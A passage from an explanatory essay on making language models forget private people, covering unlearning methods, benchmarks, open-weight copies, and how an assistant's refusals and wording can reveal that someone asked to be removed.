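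Partitioned training reduces the work. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers by vote. If the report is in part seven, the developer retrains only that model, starting from a version saved just before it reached the report. But large language models usually learn from all their data together, and 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it may be much worse. If copies of the report are in twelve parts, the developer has to retrain twelve models.

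A model asked about something absent from its training data may answer anyway. *Confess What You Know* includes a question about the gender identity of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author. The comparison model, which represents perfect forgetting because it never saw information about her, gave a rambling answer that her name was "a term used to identify the gender of a person". A model with no information about the accountant might likewise make up a career for her.

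Developers regularly train new models, so leaving the report out of the next one's training data costs far less than retraining the current one. Until then, removing the report from search results and checking drafts with a second model would probably give the accountant most of what she asked for, and would be much better for the sculptor than a name filter.

### Tests of unlearning on people

Researchers compare unlearning methods with benchmarks, which test each method on the same forgetting task and the same questions. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns about all of them and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a second model that never learned about the forgotten ones. A statistical test then estimates how easily the two models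 can be told apart. None of the methods Maini's team tried worked well.

RWKU, also from 2024, uses 200 famous real people. The researcher gets a name but no list of facts to forget, which is closer to what a developer would get from someone like the accountant. About 13,000 questions test whether the model has forgotten the person, including some written to trick it into answering. Others test what it should still know about related subjects. But as Staufer points out, the benchmark covers only well-known people and a narrow range of facts.

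Wikipedia Person Unlearning gets nearer to ordinary people by choosing 100 of the least-viewed people on Wikipedia. Researchers have since made its tests of collateral damage stricter:

| Test | What the model has to forget | What it should keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU | A few of 200 invented authors | The other authors and general knowledge |
| RWKU | Famous people, from their names alone | Knowledge of related subjects |
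| *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) | Little-viewed people on Wikipedia | Linked people and places, such as Paris after it forgets a Parisian |
| *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) | Two such people at a time | 100 other people, and unrelated facts from the same Wikipedia text |
| *FAME* | Invented actors, either whole or fact by fact | The remaining facts and actors |

None of these designs seems to include namesakes. A method could therefore do well on all five and still make the sculptor disappear.

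According to research that *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews, many methods also make a model forget the listed facts but not the person, and the results depend heavily on how good the list is. In *Confess What You Know*, two models went through unlearning with questions written in different styles, one of them RWKU's, and both could still state that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) examines the problem in models that handle both images and text, where a photograph might identify someone whose name the model no longer recognizes.

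A benchmark can also reward a false answer. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows what a model wrote about Stephen King before and after unlearning. The model first correctly named *Carrie* as his first published novel, but after unlearning it named Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. It also changed the date of an award King received from 2003 to 2012. The paper calls these outputs "corrected". They show that the original answer is gone, but someone who asks a developer to make a model forget a lost tribunal case probably wouldn't want it to falsely mention a fraud conviction instead.

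Even when a model passes tests of unlearning, people can often recover the information that was supposed to be removed. *PrivUn* (2026) describes this as shallow forgetting of personal data. Unlearning can reduce how often ordinary users come across the tribunal case, but the developer shouldn't promise the accountant that the information is gone.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. Nobody can recall these open-weight models. A name filter, a second model or a list of blocked pages protects the accountant only in the developer's own service, because people who run a copy can leave these out. Unlearning and refusal training change the parameters, so they also protect the accountant in copies that people download after the change.

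According to Grasshoff and colleagues, people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. The developer could publish a new version without the tribunal case, but a recruitment company that downloaded the old one would have no particular reason to replace it. The accountant may not know which model the company uses. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could come with a way to receive updates, as other software does, though the files are very large and nobody could force people to install them.

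Grasshoff and colleagues warn that someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning may be able to learn about the removed data. If the developer publishes both versions, anyone can compare them.

Open-weight developers therefore have to take most precautions before they release a model. They can filter the training data to remove contact details and sites that compile personal information, and use something like WikiMem to test the model on a sample of private people. These steps can't help someone who first learns about the model after its release, but they protect people who would never have known to ask. An old copy also threatens the accountant less as its information ages, unless its user connects it to a search engine.

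### Declining without revealing the request

Any visible refusal can reveal that there is something to find. When ChatGPT declined to discuss the scandal in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it said that someone had an approved request to remove information about the two people's relationship. The user had asked only whether they had met. The refusal made it fairly obvious that they had, and that at least one of them would rather people didn't know.

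Leaving out the explanation doesn't entirely solve this. In 2024, users worked out several of the names on ChatGPT's list from an error message alone. A client could ask about Clara Wenlow and then about another accountant at the same firm, and notice that the assistant declines only the question about Clara. If the assistant answered that question last month, the client may also guess that Clara has complained since.

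A clarifying question can reveal that someone has asked not to be discussed. Suppose an accountant named Clara Wenlow has made that request. If a user asks about Clara Wenlow, an assistant might list a sculptor, a botanist and a cardiologist by that name and ask which one the user means. A client of the accountant will wonder why she isn't on the list. It would be safer to ask which Clara Wenlow the user means without listing any.

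An assistant that declines to discuss someone can reveal that the person asked not to be discussed. Intelligence agencies have long had a similar problem. In the 1970s, when journalists asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA had used to try to raise a Soviet submarine, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any records. Such a reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when there is no secret. When an assistant declines, its wording should likewise be wording it could also use for people who never made a request.

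| What the assistant writes about the accountant | Whether it is honest | What it gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She has asked us not to discuss her." | Yes | The request, and a hint that she has something to hide |
| "I can't discuss her for legal reasons." | Only if the law requires it | That there is a restriction, and users may imagine something worse |
| "I don't know anything about her." | Only if it really has no information | Nothing, unless the user finds the report elsewhere |
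| "She has never been involved in a lawsuit." | No | Nothing, but it misleads anyone who relies on it |
| A short profile that doesn't mention the case | Yes, if it doesn't claim to be complete | Nothing, unless the user asks about lawsuits |
| "I don't look up private people's old legal disputes." | Yes, if that is the rule for everyone | Nothing about her in particular |

"I don't know" is the hardest response to judge because whether it is true depends on the method used. If a name filter or an instruction blocked the answer, the assistant still has the information and the statement is false. After successful unlearning, it may be true. Gu and colleagues count this response as honest only if it reflects what the model still knows and doesn't change when the user asks again.

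If a developer removes a report of a lawsuit from an assistant's search results, the assistant can truthfully write that it found no such report in the pages it saw. But the developer has misled the user, even if the assistant hasn't. A notice on every answer about a private person, like the one Google shows on searches for names, would help correct this.

The general rule about old legal disputes is the best of these wordings for a direct question. It is true, it directs the client to other sources, and the client can test it on other accountants without learning anything about Clara. The assistant can still discuss the sculptor's lawsuit against a gallery if it is part of her public career, because her role explains the different treatment. If a client pastes in the newspaper report and asks what the tribunal decided, the assistant can explain the decision because there is no longer a secret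 to protect.

One drawback of such a rule is that it applies to people who never wanted it. An accountant who exposed a fraud at her firm, lost her job and won her tribunal case may be proud of what she did. If she is still a private person, the assistant won't mention the case when a client asks about her past disputes, and she will have to tell the client herself.
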